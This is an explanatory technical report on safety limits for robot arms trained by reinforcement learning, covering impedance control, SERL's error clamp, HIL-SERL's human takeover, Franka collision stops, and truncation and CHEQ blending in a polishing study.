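# Force, workspace and collision limits for robot arms that learn by reinforcement

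## How a learning robot arm is controlled and limited

A robot arm is a chain of motor-driven joints with a gripper or tool, the end-effector, at its free end. Conventionally, an engineer writes the arm's path and checks it before the arm runs at full speed. In reinforcement learning, a program instead finds movements by trial and error, scoring the results and changing itself so that high-scoring movements become more likely. Nobody has checked those movements beforehand, and many arms are strong enough to break a part, their own gripper or a person's finger. Anyone who trains an arm this way therefore has to limit where it may go and how hard it may push, and decide when it must stop.

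### Learning by trial and error

In *How to Train Your Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ibarz, Tan and colleagues (2020) describe a policy as the function that maps what the robot observes to what it does next. The observation may be a camera image, a set of joint angles or a force reading. The action is often a small movement of the end-effector. The reward is a number that scores the result. An attempt, called an episode, runs from a starting position until the task succeeds, time runs out or something stops the arm. A person or a script then resets the scene. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward, r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

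The reward accounts for force only if an engineer includes it. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two-armed robots to push pins into 4 mm holes. The reward was 1 if the pin was fully inserted and held there, and 0 otherwise. Such a reward is the same whether the pin slides in or the arm forces it in.

To find better actions, the policy has to try some that look worse, usually by adding random noise to its choices. Ibarz and colleagues report that this leads to self-collisions, collisions with obstacles, and, when the noise at one step is unrelated to the noise at the next, jerky motion that can damage gearboxes and motors. Smoothing the noise reduces the jerks but does little to prevent collisions. Many tasks also involve contact. An arm learning to insert a peg will hit the plate around the hole many times before it finds the hole. The same review gives a training time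 of two to four hours on the robot for simple skills, such as opening a door or stacking toy bricks. The risk continues after training. Policies that had passed every safety check in simulation still occasionally misbehaved on the real robot, and simple checks on torque, power or acceleration then shut it down.

### A slow policy above a fast controller

A learned policy usually sets a target, and a separate controller drives the motors to move the arm towards it. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks*, a survey by Zhang, Dai and colleagues (2025), notes that learning methods for contact tasks mostly output a target pose (a position and an orientation), a force or a stiffness, and leave the motor torques to the controller. This arrangement is much older than deep learning. Neville Hogan's *Impedance Control* (1985) assumed a supervisor that plans the movement and a real-time controller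 that carries it out without immediate correction from the supervisor.

The policy runs much more slowly than the controller below it. In *Learning Robotic Manipulation Skills Using an Adaptive Force-Impedance Action Space* (2021), Ulmer, Aljalbout and colleagues used a policy that chose actions at 20 Hz (20 times a second) above a controller that ran at 1,000 Hz. The policy in *Compliance for Free* (2026) replans at about 10 Hz, also above a 1,000 Hz controller. In *OmniVIC* (2025), a vision-language model, which takes in images and text, updates its view of the scene only about once a second. Some recent policies are faster. *Tune to Learn* (2026) reports a policy running at 50 Hz, and Xiao and colleagues run theirs at 30 Hz above joint controllers at 100 Hz.

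The difference in speed between the policy and the controller matters when the arm touches something. At 20 decisions a second, the policy acts every 50 milliseconds, and an arm moving at 0.2 m/s covers 10 mm in that time. If the arm meets a table just after a decision, the controller runs about fifty cycles before the policy can respond. Only the controller or the layers beneath it can limit the force during that interval. *URF* (2026) criticizes work on robot learning because it tends to treat the controller as an implementation detail, although the controller applies the policy's choice to the physical world. Even a more capable policy depends on the controller. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about the large models that now turn spoken instructions into robot actions. Such a model may pick a sensible plan, but the layers below it still have to keep contact forces within bounds.

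### The spring and the damper

A controller that tracks position as tightly as possible is poorly suited to a learning arm. Hogan argued that an arm can impose a force or a motion along any one direction, but never both. A rigid table stops the end-effector at its surface. If the target position is inside the table, the controller will increase the force until something gives way or a motor reaches its limit.

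Impedance control makes the arm behave like a spring and damper pulling towards the target. The usual form, as in *IMPACT* (2026), is

F = K(x_target − x) − D·v

where F is the force the controller asks for at the end-effector, x is the actual position, v is the velocity, K is the stiffness in newtons per metre and D is the damping. (Hogan's version has a further term for the arm's apparent mass, which many later controllers leave out.) In each cycle the controller reads the joint angles, works out where the end-effector is, computes F from the formula and converts F into a torque for each joint. It needs no force sensor for this, because the force follows from the distance to the target.

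If the stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the policy places the target 10 mm below the surface of a rigid table, the arm comes to rest on the surface. Because v is then zero, the damping term disappears and the arm presses on the table with 1,000 N/m × 0.010 m = 10 N, about the weight of a one-kilogram bag of flour, for as long as the target stays there. At 300 N/m, which *Compliance for Free* treats as a conventional setting, the same error produces 3 N. A soft surface also reduces the force. If the arm's stiffness is 1,000 N/m and the surface is a foam pad of equal stiffness, the pad compresses by 5 mm and the force is 5 N.

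The formula leaves out two effects that recur in real systems. First, low stiffness alone does not cap the force, because the policy can keep moving the target. If each of ten further decisions moves the target 10 mm deeper, the force rises from 10 N to 110 N. One remedy is reference clamping, which keeps the target within a fixed distance of the arm's actual pose. Second, an arm with low stiffness can still hit hard, because the force in the first instant of a collision depends mainly on the arm's moving mass, its speed and the hardness of the two surfaces. Hogan stated that no controller can remove the effects of the arm's inertia, although it can change how heavy the arm seems from outside.

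In the simplest arrangement, an engineer sets the stiffness K and damping D once. With variable impedance, the policy chooses them too, so the arm can be soft while it searches for a hole and stiff while it presses a part into place. Ulmer and colleagues instead had the controller raise stiffness when the arm strays from its target and otherwise let it decay. This saves energy and, in their wiping test, kept the tool on its path. However, an obstacle that holds the arm away from its target for long enough will also make it stiffer.

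### Where a limit can sit

Engineers can place limits at several points between the policy and the physical arm. These points differ in whether the limit acts before the arm touches anything and whether the policy can learn to get around it with further training.

The simplest way to limit a learning arm is to restrict the actions it can take. In the grasping systems that Ibarz and colleagues describe, the program samples candidate actions and rejects any that would take the arm outside the volume above a bin or break a geometric constraint. This volume is a workspace limit. The check acts before contact, and if it is sound, the end-effector stays within the limit regardless of training. But the check can only use what is in its model of the scene. The model doesn't include the objects in the bin, so the arm can still press on them, and a force sensor at the end-effector stops the motion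 on impact.

Limits in the controller, such as a low stiffness, a clamp on the target and a cap on motor torque, take effect during contact. Xiao and colleagues cap the gripper's torque so that a misaligned pin ends in a stall when nobody is there to intervene. The cap probably works in part because a pin held with limited force slips before the arm can push hard through it. If so, the cap would help much less when the gripper's own body strikes the fixture. A policy cannot learn to exceed a fixed cap, but it can learn to arrive faster and hit harder. Where it also chooses the stiffness, the only firm bound is the range an engineer has allowed. *OmniVIC* allows a stiffness of 300 to 1,000, so the same misplaced target can produce more than three times as much force at the top of the range as at the bottom.

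A rule can also end the attempt, which is called truncation. In *ENPIRE*, Xiao and colleagues fail the task at once and start an automatic reset when the arm leaves its safe region. A boundary in space can end the attempt before contact, whereas a force threshold can do so only when the arm is already pressing on something. Ending an attempt changes its total reward, so the policy may learn either to avoid the limit or to trigger it. If every second of an attempt reduces the reward, a quick crash may score better than a long struggle, and training will then favour the crash. The limits in *ENPIRE* also need protection because coding agents, programs that write and test software, revise the training code. The agents help to build the safety limits in a first stage, with human feedback, and cannot change them in the next.

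A force limit is weakest when it is set in the training objective, because it changes the arm's behaviour only in later attempts, after contact has happened, and can't stop the current one. An engineer can subtract a penalty for force from the reward, or use a constrained objective, which maximises reward while keeping an expected cost below a budget. Ibarz and colleagues found penalties hard to tune and constraints usually better, although a very tight constraint slows learning because it leaves too little room to explore. An arm that accepts a force penalty in order to succeed is hardly misbehaving, since the objective rewards that trade. Expected cost can also stay within budget while one attempt in a hundred ends in a hard blow, because it is an average.

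A safety shield is a separate program that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could be unsafe. It is meant to act before contact, or before contact becomes too forceful, and the policy cannot override it. Its protection depends on what it can predict. Zhang and colleagues point out that contact switches abruptly between free motion, impact, sticking and sliding, and that a mathematical guarantee for one of these often fails in the next. In their example, a robot is told to wipe a table without pressing on a cup, but its vision model mistakes the cup for part of the table. The plan looks fine, and only a shield that monitors the contact force and the no-touch region stops the arm. This example supports using shields, but if the same vision model also defines the no-touch region, only the force check is unaffected by the mistake.

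### Ordinary software limits and safety-rated functions

Finally, the robot itself imposes limits. Franka Robotics' *Control Interface Specification and Robot Limits* gives bounds on speed, acceleration and the rate at which torque may change for the Franka Research 3, the arm used in several of the experiments above. A command that breaks a necessary condition aborts the motion immediately. Researchers write their own code to stay inside these bounds. For example, *Tune to Learn* limits changes in torque to 990 N·m per second, just under Franka's limit of 1,000. The arm also reports estimated outside forces and detected collisions 1,000 times a second, according to Franka Robotics' *Franka Control Interface Overview*.

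Features like these are useful, but they are not safety-rated functions. A safety-rated function is a stop or limit whose hardware and software meet a standard for how often it may fail. Franka's support pages list the thresholds for contact and collision detection among the arm's ordinary software commands, next to the command that sets the payload's weight, so a training script with a misplaced decimal point could raise them. If a limit runs on the same computer as the policy, one crash can disable both.

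A safety-rated function usually duplicates sensors and processors, stops the arm when the duplicates disagree, and keeps its settings separate from the program that moves the arm. It can act before contact, for instance by stopping the arm when someone enters a zone, or after contact, by stopping the arm when the force exceeds a set threshold. Training cannot alter the function, but a policy can still do damage below that threshold. The rating describes how reliable the function is, not how strict its limit is. Ordinary code may limit the arm to 5 N while the safety-rated stop triggers only at 100 N.

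### People, robot and workpiece

Limits have to protect things that break at different forces. For the robot, the main concern is damage to gearboxes, motors and gripper fingers. Franka lists a maximum torque of 87 N·m for each of the four joints nearest the base of the Research 3, which corresponds to roughly 174 N at half a metre from a joint's axis. A limit at that level may be reasonable for the joint, but it would not protect a cable that must not be loaded beyond 5 N, an example that Zhang and colleagues use. Choosing the lowest figure fails as well, because the wiping task in Ulmer and colleagues' experiment required a steady 10 N, which a 5 N cap would have prevented.

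Lowering an arm's numerical limits is not enough to make it safe around people. The permissible force depends on which part of the body is hit and whether the person can pull away. The arm's elbow may hit someone without a force sensor at the wrist detecting it, and the forearm can swing at full speed even when the gripper's force is limited. A workspace limit that keeps the arm away from a camera stand does not protect someone who reaches into the permitted region.

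The three also differ in when contact must stay within limits. An arm may survive hundreds of attempts that end at a force threshold, and cheap pins can be replaced if they break while the policy learns. If the workpiece is irreplaceable or the arm could hit someone's hand, even the first contact must stay within limits.

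## Limiting contact force inside the controller: SERL and HIL-SERL

*SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a free software package, developed mainly at the University of California, Berkeley, that includes a form of reference clamping later projects have reused. The package combines a learning algorithm, tools for computing rewards and resetting the scene, and a controller for the Franka Panda arm, so that other laboratories can train a real arm from camera images in about an hour. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes its successor, HIL-SERL, which keeps the controller and lets a person take over the arm during training.

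### How the clamp works

SERL's policy sends a new target ten times a second to an impedance controller that runs at 1,000 Hz, so each target stays in force for 100 controller cycles. The controller computes

F = k_p·e + k_d·ė

where e is the tracking error (the distance from the arm to its target), and k_p and k_d are the stiffness and damping of the spring and damper described earlier. Here the damping acts on ė, the rate at which the error changes, and not on the arm's own speed. Two smaller terms complete the published formula: a feed-forward force, which the software can command directly, and a correction for the Coriolis forces that arise when several joints turn at once.

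Lowering the stiffness would reduce the force from a misplaced target but make the arm less accurate. If friction in the joints resists motion with the equivalent of 4 N at the gripper, an arm with a stiffness of 2,000 N/m stops 2 mm short of its target. At 200 N/m, the default in TU Dresden's copy of Franka's example controller, it stops 20 mm short, which is too far to fit a connector.

Luo, Hu and colleagues keep the stiffness high and limit e instead. In every cycle, the controller measures the distance between the arm and the target. If that distance exceeds a set value Δ, the controller replaces the target with a point only Δ away from the arm before computing the force. When a table stops the arm, this nearer target stays Δ below the surface, however deep the original target is. In free space the arm moves, so the nearer target moves ahead of it. In *SERL Franka Controllers*, the notes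 to the released code, Luo and Xu give this as the reason the arm can be both compliant and accurate.

### Deriving the force bound

The clamp guarantees that e lies between −Δ and +Δ in every cycle. The spring term is therefore at most k_p·Δ. For the damping term, the controller can estimate ė from two successive errors, as (e_now − e_previous)·f, where f is the number of cycles per second. Both errors lie within the clamp, so they differ by at most 2Δ, and ė is at most 2Δ·f. Adding the two terms gives

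|F| ≤ k_p·Δ + 2·k_d·Δ·f

The released test script for ROS (Robot Operating System, a common framework for robot software), *test.py*, sets Δ to 5 mm. It doesn't set the stiffness or damping, so this example uses illustrative gains of k_p = 2,000 N/m and k_d = 89 N·s/m, with f = 1,000 Hz. This damping is about what a one-kilogram mass on such a spring needs to settle without oscillating. The spring term is 2,000 × 0.005 = 10 N, and the damping term is 2 × 89 × 0.005 × 1,000 = 890 N.

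A bound of 900 N would offer little protection, but the second term's maximum is close to unreachable. To reach it, the error would have to go from 5 mm on one side of the target to 5 mm on the other within a millisecond, a relative speed of 10 m/s. No arm of this kind moves that fast. The target could move that fast if the policy reversed its command and the clamp moved from one side of the arm to the other in a single cycle. However, SERL smooths the policy's target before the controller uses it, which spreads such a reversal over many cycles. Over 50 milliseconds, the same 10 mm change would produce about 18 N. Franka also limits how fast torque may change. On the newer Research 3, a joint's torque can change by only 1 N·m per cycle, which changes the force half a metre from the joint by about 2 N.

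When the arm pushes steadily, nothing moves, so only the spring term remains. The arm pushes with 10 N as long as the policy keeps setting targets below the surface. An engineer should compare this steady force with what a part can withstand.

The bound needs some correction because the test script sets the clamp separately for each axis. An arm at its limit along all three axes has an error of 8.7 mm and pushes with 17 N. The bound also omits the feed-forward and Coriolis terms, and it holds only if k_p is a true stiffness at the end-effector. *Intent-guided Adaptive Stiffening for Visuomotor Policies under Unknown Resistance* (2026) uses a controller that multiplies its gains by the arm's inertia, so the actual stiffness varies with the arm's posture and the same Δ allows different forces in different positions.

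That work also gives a reason to worry more about the error than about the stiffness. The controller's virtual spring stores ½·k_p·e² of energy, which grows in proportion to the stiffness but with the square of the error. At 2,000 N/m, a 5 mm error stores 0.025 joules and a 100 mm error stores 10 joules, 400 times as much. If an obstacle suddenly gives way, the arm releases that energy as motion.

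### Why the clamp sits in the fast loop

Luo, Hu and colleagues decided against the simpler option of forbidding the policy from asking for large movements, because a delicate part may need a Δ of only micrometres. If Δ were 50 micrometres and the policy could move only that far per action, at ten actions a second it would need 2,000 actions, or more than three minutes, to travel 10 cm to the socket. Learning from attempts that long would be slow and unstable.

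With the clamp in the fast loop, the policy can command a large movement and the controller can advance its target by up to Δ in each cycle. If the controller runs M cycles per action, the clamp does not block free motion as long as M·Δ is at least as large as the largest action. With M = 100 and Δ = 5 mm, the target can advance 0.5 m during one action. With Δ = 50 micrometres, it can advance 5 mm, 100 times as far as if the same limit applied to each of the policy's actions.

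The 0.5 m figure applies to the target, and the arm will lag behind it. A spring limited to 10 N needs time to accelerate several kilograms of arm. If the damping acts on the arm's own speed, as in the simpler formula given earlier, the arm also stops accelerating once damping balances the spring, at 10 ÷ 89 = 0.11 m/s. The released script supports this. With the 5 mm clamp on, it commands the arm to rise in 2 cm steps, one every 0.2 seconds, and prints a message that the motion should be slower because the maximum force is limited. Luo, Hu and colleagues show a log of a fast free movement that the clamp does not affect, so a suitable setting exists, but a tight clamp slows the arm somewhat even in free space.

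### Limiting force without a force sensor

Luo, Hu and colleagues limit force with a clamp that needs only the arm's position, which the controller already measures. They give two reasons for not relying on a force sensor to tell the arm when to stop pushing. Force sensors are noisy, and the right hardware and calibration are hard to get. Even with a good force threshold, someone still has to design motions that respect it and let the policy learn. The policy does receive force readings, along with the camera images.

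Later work weakens the first reason. *From a Single Demonstration to a General Policy for Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) feeds readings from a wrist sensor into the part of the controller that moves the target. In tests with limits of 5 N and 10 N, the controller held the chosen force at stiffnesses from 500 to 2,500 N/m. Under SERL's clamp, raising the stiffness across that range would make the force five times as large unless someone also reduced Δ.

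*Contact Harness* (2026) addresses the second reason with a rule. When the force along an axis already exceeds a soft limit, the program discards any part of the next step that would push further into the contact along that axis. Movement along the surface or away from it continues, and the program doesn't make up the discarded part later. The rule doesn't apply to rotation.

The choice depends on which failure is more likely. A force sensor that reads low lets the arm push too hard, and SERL's clamp avoids this risk because it doesn't use one. But the clamp limits the force the controller commands, which may differ from the actual contact force, and someone has to convert a safe force into a distance for each stiffness. Using both seems better than either alone. Force readings can also improve the policy itself. In *HiL-ResRL* (2026), a policy that received them succeeded in 93% of attempts,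 compared with 50% without them.

### Later uses of the clamp

Other projects have adopted the clamp or the controller that contains it. RLinf, a newer training framework, still has users install the SERL controller, as described in *Real-World RL with Franka*. CRISP's *Available controllers* lists a "clipped" impedance setting for the Franka Research 3. Its developers describe this setting as very stiff but safe because the error is so tightly limited, though they usually use an ordinary impedance setting with softer contact.

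*Potential-Field Action Representation for Reinforcement Learning in Contact-Rich Manipulation* (2026) builds the distance limit into the policy's actions. The policy shapes a field that pulls the target along, and the method bounds both the target's speed and its distance from the arm. These bounds limit the force and the energy the moving target can add each second, which is at most distance × stiffness × target speed. For 5 mm, 2,000 N/m and 0.1 m/s, the maximum is one joule per second. The proof requires fixed gains, so it would not apply directly to a policy that also chooses its stiffness.

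### What the experiments measured

The main SERL experiments used a Panda arm with cameras on its wrist or beside the bins. For each task, a person guided the arm through 20 demonstrations with a SpaceMouse, a knob that controls movement in all directions. The arm then went through training on the real hardware and 100 test attempts. Researchers at the University of Washington repeated the exercise with a 3D-printed peg after less than three hours of setup. The table lists these results and a selection from HIL-SERL.

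| System | Task | Training time | Demonstrations | Successes | Stated limit on contact force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SERL | Inserting a component into a circuit board | 20 min | 20 | 100 of 100 | Clamp |
| SERL | Routing a cable into a clip | 31 min | 20 | 100 of 100 | Clamp |
| SERL | Moving an object between bins and back | 105 min for two policies | 20 | 100 of 100 | Clamp |
| SERL, Washington | Inserting a peg | 19 min | 20 | 100 of 100 | Clamp |
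| HIL-SERL | Inserting a memory card | 1.5 h | 20 | 100 of 100 | Clamp |
| HIL-SERL | Fitting a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 20 | 100 of 100 | Clamp |
| HIL-SERL | Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 h | 30 | 100 of 100 | None |
| HIL-SERL | Flipping an object in a pan | 1 h | 20 | 100 of 100 | None |

SERL's policy succeeded about ten times as often on the circuit board and five times as often on the cable as policies that only imitated people, even when those policies had 100 demonstrations. Trial and error on the real arm therefore improved the results, and the controller had to limit the contact forces it produced.

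Neither paper tests the clamp's effect separately. Luo, Hu and colleagues call the clamp crucial for learning tasks that involve contact, but they report no training run without it. Luo, Xu and colleagues removed the demonstrations and the human corrections to see what each contributed, but did not remove the clamp. The logs that show the clamp working while the arm is driven against a hard surface plot positions but not contact forces. The two papers therefore don't show how many parts the clamp saved or how close the actual force came to the bound.

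The memory-card policy learned from 32,000 steps, with at most 100 steps per attempt, so the arm made at least 320 attempts. After the arm had trained on the card and three other motherboard tasks, the researchers ran the whole assembly and the computer booted. They take this as a sign that training had not damaged the components, which seems fair, although the evidence is indirect. A person was also correcting the arm during those attempts, and the movements were probably gentler than the task list suggests. *RL-100* (2025) notes that evaluations of SERL and HIL-SERL typically limit wrist rotation and favour nearly flat movements.

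### A person who can take over

In HIL-SERL, a person watches the training and can take over at any time by moving the SpaceMouse, which overrides the policy's commands until the person lets go. The program saves these corrections with both the demonstrations and the policy's own experience. Each training update draws equally from the two stores, so the corrections have a lasting effect on what the policy learns. In the published training curves, the share of steps under human control falls to zero as the policy improves.

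Luo, Xu and colleagues describe taking over from the policy when it is stuck or heading for a state it cannot recover from. Taking over is partly a safeguard, but most of the advice in HIL-SERL's *Training on Franka Arm Walkthrough* is about teaching. Early in training, the developers let the arm move at random for 20 to 30 steps, or two to three seconds, before guiding the part towards the slot. They help often enough that at least a third of the early attempts earn a reward. Later they hold back unless the policy keeps repeating a mistake. Sometimes they cause a mistake on purpose, such as dropping a USB plug near the motherboard, so that the policy can practise recovering.

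The person's corrections help the robot learn. With 200 demonstrations and no corrections, the success rate was 48% for inserting the memory card and zero for assembling a car dashboard. With corrections and far fewer demonstrations, both rates reached 100%. These rates don't measure how many collisions the person prevented.

A person is also too slow to limit contact force. In the 0.3 seconds a person might take to react, the controller runs about 300 cycles and an arm moving at 0.1 m/s travels 3 cm. A person can see that the arm is about to drag a cable off the table, but not that a memory card is taking 30 N instead of 10 N. The two safeguards complement each other reasonably well, because the clamp limits how hard the arm pushes while the person reacts, and the person's own commands go through the same controller.

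The operator's ability to take over also depends on software. According to SERL's release notes (rail-berkeley, *Releases*), an early version converted the operator's corrections between the gripper's and the base's coordinates in the wrong direction, and experiments in which the two were not aligned did not work. When a correction has the wrong effect, the operator may not understand why in time.

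Taking over becomes harder when the robot has more joints. *How to Learn from What a Human Would Avoid?* (2026) extends the approach to a robot hand with 16 joints, where each mistake uses up robot time and requires a reset. In *HiFun* (2026), operators steered an arm and hand directly with a glove and a device called Gello, but for some contact tasks they could not make reliable corrections often enough for a comparison with HIL-SERL. *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) replaces the person with automatic corrections and needs no more training time than HIL-SERL on five of six tasks. This saves labour but also removes the reason for someone to watch the robot, so a laboratory that adopts it should decide separately who will stop the arm.

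HIL-SERL also has a workspace limit. Users following the walkthrough set a box of permitted poses that allows safe exploration. A HIL-SERL guide hosted by D-Robotics lists joint and end-effector bounds among the measures that protect the hardware. But the box cannot protect the motherboard, which has to be inside it.

### Two tasks that command force directly

The tasks in the last two rows of the table need quick acceleration, so Luo, Xu and colleagues bypass the spring. In Jenga whipping, the arm swings a flexible whip to knock one block out of a tower. In object flipping, it tosses an object in a pan attached to its end. For both tasks, the policy outputs two forces and a turning force ten times a second, and the controller converts them directly into joint torques. Because there is no target position, there is no tracking error to clamp.

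The researchers state no cap on the force. The policy's outputs run from −1 to 1, so the factor that converts them into newtons must set some ceiling, but they don't give that factor. The arm's own torque limits and collision stop also bound the force. A person can help little, since a Jenga attempt lasts only two seconds and the researchers call live corrections impractical for the whip and undesirable for both tasks.

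Removing the spring affects speed as well as force. A spring pulls less as the arm nears its target, but a commanded force keeps accelerating the arm until the policy changes it. The danger was modest in these two tasks because only a whip or a pan was supposed to touch anything. I would not assume the same for a rigid tool, or for an arm that someone might reach towards.

### What a clamped arm can still damage

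The clamp does not cap the force of an impact. For a simple collision, the peak force is roughly v·√(m·k), where v is the speed, m is the moving mass and k is the combined stiffness of the two surfaces. A mass of 3 kg and a stiffness of 100,000 N/m are plausible for a light arm hitting something hard. With those values, the peak is about 60 N at 0.11 m/s, six times the steady limit of 10 N. At 0.5 m/s it is about 270 N.

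Whether a clamped arm can reach 0.5 m/s depends on the damping. If the damping acts on the arm's speed, the example arm levels off at 0.11 m/s. In SERL's published formula, the damping acts on the change in the error, which is zero while the clamp holds the target a constant distance ahead. Without friction, a force of 10 N would then accelerate a 3 kg mass to 0.5 m/s in less than 4 cm. A separate speed limit would prevent this.

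Contact away from the gripper is another weakness. The controller computes its error at the end-effector, so the 10 N limit applies there. If the gripper is 0.6 m from the base joint's axis, 10 N corresponds to a torque of 6 N·m. The same torque produces 20 N at an elbow 0.3 m from the axis, and the elbow may also hit the obstacle at speed.

Rotation can also produce large forces in a small space. The test script allows a rotational error of 0.04 radians. With an illustrative rotational stiffness of 100 N·m per radian, the controller can apply a torque of 4 N·m. If a peg jams against the walls of its hole at two points 20 mm apart, that torque presses on each wall with 200 N, even though the straight-line push is still within 10 N. For insertion tasks, the force from rotation may matter more than the straight-line force.

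The clamp does not account for the shape of the contact, so even a force that stays at 10 N can do harm if it acts on a small enough area. Over a square centimetre, 10 N gives a pressure of 0.1 megapascals, but on a burr with an area of 0.1 mm² it gives 100 megapascals, enough to scratch or pierce many materials.

The clamp is ordinary software, and users can change Δ from a graphical tool or with a few lines of Python. It also has to run on time. Luo and Xu explain that people who want to run CUDA, Nvidia's software for computing on graphics cards, on the same machine as the controller can tell the robot's driver to ignore its real-time requirement. This is convenient for training, but if a controller cycle runs late, the clamp is applied late too.

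### The Franka arm's collision stop

Franka arms have a second layer that covers some of these gaps. The arm measures torque in its joints, subtracts what its own weight and motion should produce, and treats the rest as outside force. It reports a contact when that force passes a lower threshold, and registers a collision and stops when it passes a higher one. Because the sensors are in the joints, the arm can detect a blow to its elbow that a sensor at the wrist would miss.

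The stop acts only after contact, so it cannot remove the first peak of an impact. It also depends on an accurate model of what the arm is carrying. The HIL-SERL walkthrough tells users to enter the mass of the wrist cameras. If someone leaves out a 200-gram camera, the contact-force estimate is off by about 2 N before the arm touches anything.

Users can change the thresholds and have reason to set them high for contact tasks, because an arm that stops at every touch cannot learn insertion. Rust Digger's *cartesian_impedance_control*, an example program for Franka arms, includes a warning that it uses high collision thresholds and that the user should keep the stop button at hand.

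The clamp makes lower collision thresholds practical. If ordinary pushing stays near 10 N, a threshold of 30 N leaves room for normal contact and still stops the arm when a wedged peg drags it off course or its elbow presses against a shelf. Neither Berkeley paper gives the thresholds its arms used. A training program can also end an attempt at a force below the threshold, before the arm's own stop interrupts the run.

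## Ending the attempt when a limit is crossed: robotic polishing at RWTH Aachen

Cramer, Jäschke and Trimpe (2025), in *CHEQ-ing the Box*, used truncation as a safeguard while a robot arm at RWTH Aachen University learned to polish. They combined it with CHEQ, an algorithm that blends the learned policy with a hand-written controller. They published their limits in full, so readers can compare them with the speed of the arm and of the software.

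A polishing tool must press on a surface with a steady force while moving along it at a steady speed. Friction makes this hard to model, which is one reason to learn it by trial and error. The learned policy uses variable impedance, so it sets the arm's stiffness as well as its motion. This improved the polishing in simulation.

### The limits and what counts as a failure

The tool must stay inside a box of 0.10 × 0.80 × 0.20 m and within set ranges of orientation. It may move at up to 0.5 m/s and press with up to 25 N. It must not touch anything below a height of 1 cm, presumably so that the program can detect when the tool has slipped off the workpiece towards the table. If the arm crosses any of these limits, the program ends the attempt and gives a reward of −1.

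Each crossing counts as a failure, even if nothing breaks. A tool that moves 1 mm outside the box and a tool that hits the workpiece with 200 N each add one failure. The failure count therefore measures how often the arm left the permitted range, but not how far it went or what damage it did.

An arm that obeys the speed limit can also exceed the force limit tenfold when it hits a hard surface, before any program responds. By the estimate used earlier for SERL, a moving mass of 3 kg that hits such a surface at 0.5 m/s produces a peak force of about 270 N.

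### How an early end changes what the policy learns

Ending an attempt in the training software only adds a marker to the data. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024), which trained a four-legged robot in simulation, uses such markers to cut off future reward without resetting the robot. On a real arm, a separate command has to halt the motion or lift the tool, and the sooner that command takes effect, the more contact it prevents.

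The marker affects learning through the critic, a function that estimates how much reward is still to come. After an ordinary step, the program trains the critic towards r + γV(s′), where r is the reward just received, γ is the discount factor and V(s′) is the estimated value of the next situation. After a stop, the target is −1 + γV(s′) if the program treats the stop as an interruption, but only −1 if it treats the stop as a true end, because it then drops the second term.

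If good polishing earns a reward of 0.1 per step and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the discounted future reward is 0.1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 10. A stop with a penalty of 1 then lowers the policy's return by about 11 if it counts as a true end, but only by about 1 if it counts as an interruption.

In *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions*, Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa (2026) tested this with a simulated moon lander and an emergency stop. They started from an existing policy and treated each stop as a true end. Although stops carried no penalty, the policy learned to avoid them, and its success rate collapsed. They therefore recommend keeping the value of the next situation in the target after a stop. *Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly distinguishes attempts that run out of time from true ends, and removes the future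 value only for true ends.

A penalty of −1 can also be too small to remove the incentive to crash early. If each step subtracts 0.1 from the total reward instead of adding 0.1, crossing a limit reduces the total less than continuing for more than about ten steps. An engineer can avoid this by adding a constant to the reward for each step so that it is always positive.

### Blending the policy with a hand-written controller

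Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues (2024), in *Contextualized Hybrid Ensemble Q-learning*, introduced CHEQ with a simulated racing car. The method needs a hand-written controller that already does the task safely, though not especially well. At every step, the controller and the policy each propose an action, and the program carries out a weighted average:

a = (1 − λ)·a_controller + λ·a_policy

The policy's movement has weight λ, and the controller's has weight 1 − λ. Suppose the controller would move the arm's target 2 mm towards the workpiece and the policy would move it 10 mm. With λ = 0.2, the target moves 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 = 3.6 mm. With λ = 0.8, it moves 8.4 mm.

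To set λ, the program trains an ensemble of critics, each on a different random subset of the data. Each critic estimates the reward that will follow from the policy's proposed action. The estimates tend to be close together in situations the arm has met often and further apart in unfamiliar ones. The program computes their standard deviation, u. It sets λ to its highest permitted value when u is below a lower threshold and to its lowest when u is above an upper threshold. Between the thresholds, λ decreases linearly as u rises.

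This example uses illustrative thresholds of 0.5 and 1.5 and a permitted range for λ of 0.2 to 1. If four critics estimate 9, 9, 11 and 11, u is 1, which is halfway between the thresholds, so λ is 0.6. If they estimate 5, 5, 15 and 15, u is 5 and λ drops to 0.2. The new weight applies from the next step, so at 20 steps a second the handover comes 50 milliseconds after the disagreement.

The policy also receives λ as an input. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues show why with a simulated cart that balances a pole, where the hand-written controller always pushes left. One policy learned from the blended actions as if they were its own. It learned to apply no force when the pole was upright, so the controller's push knocked the pole over. Another policy, which learned from its own actions and received λ as an input, compensated for the push.

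Because of this compensation, a policy with a weight of λ = 0.2 may contribute more than a fifth of the result. For example, it can shift the target by 1 mm by proposing a position 5 mm away from the controller's. The weight and the permitted range of actions together cap the policy's influence on each step.

A more serious weakness is that disagreement measures inexperience rather than danger. If every critic predicts that an action will end the attempt, u is small and the policy receives its highest weight. CHEQ depends on training to stop the policy from proposing such actions. The critics can also agree on a wrong value if their data include no collision like the one about to happen.

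Even a correct handover helps only if the hand-written controller can recover. Cramer, Sabirov and colleagues tested two versions of CHEQ, each with ten trained models on ten unfamiliar tracks. The two versions completed 97 and 95 of 100 drives, while the hand-written controller completed all 100, but more slowly. In the eight failures, CHEQ had detected the unfamiliar situation and shifted control to the hand-written controller, which could not recover. A polishing arm could fail in the same way if it is already moving too fast when control shifts.

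### The comparison in simulation

In simulated polishing, standard reinforcement learning did not learn the task when the limits were in force. Without them, it learned the task but had more than 6,000 failures. CHEQ learned the task with the limits in force and had 56 failures.

A reduction of that size can determine whether training on a real arm is practical. If a person needed one minute after each failure to inspect the tool and reset the scene, 6,000 failures would require 100 hours of work, while 56 would require less than an hour.

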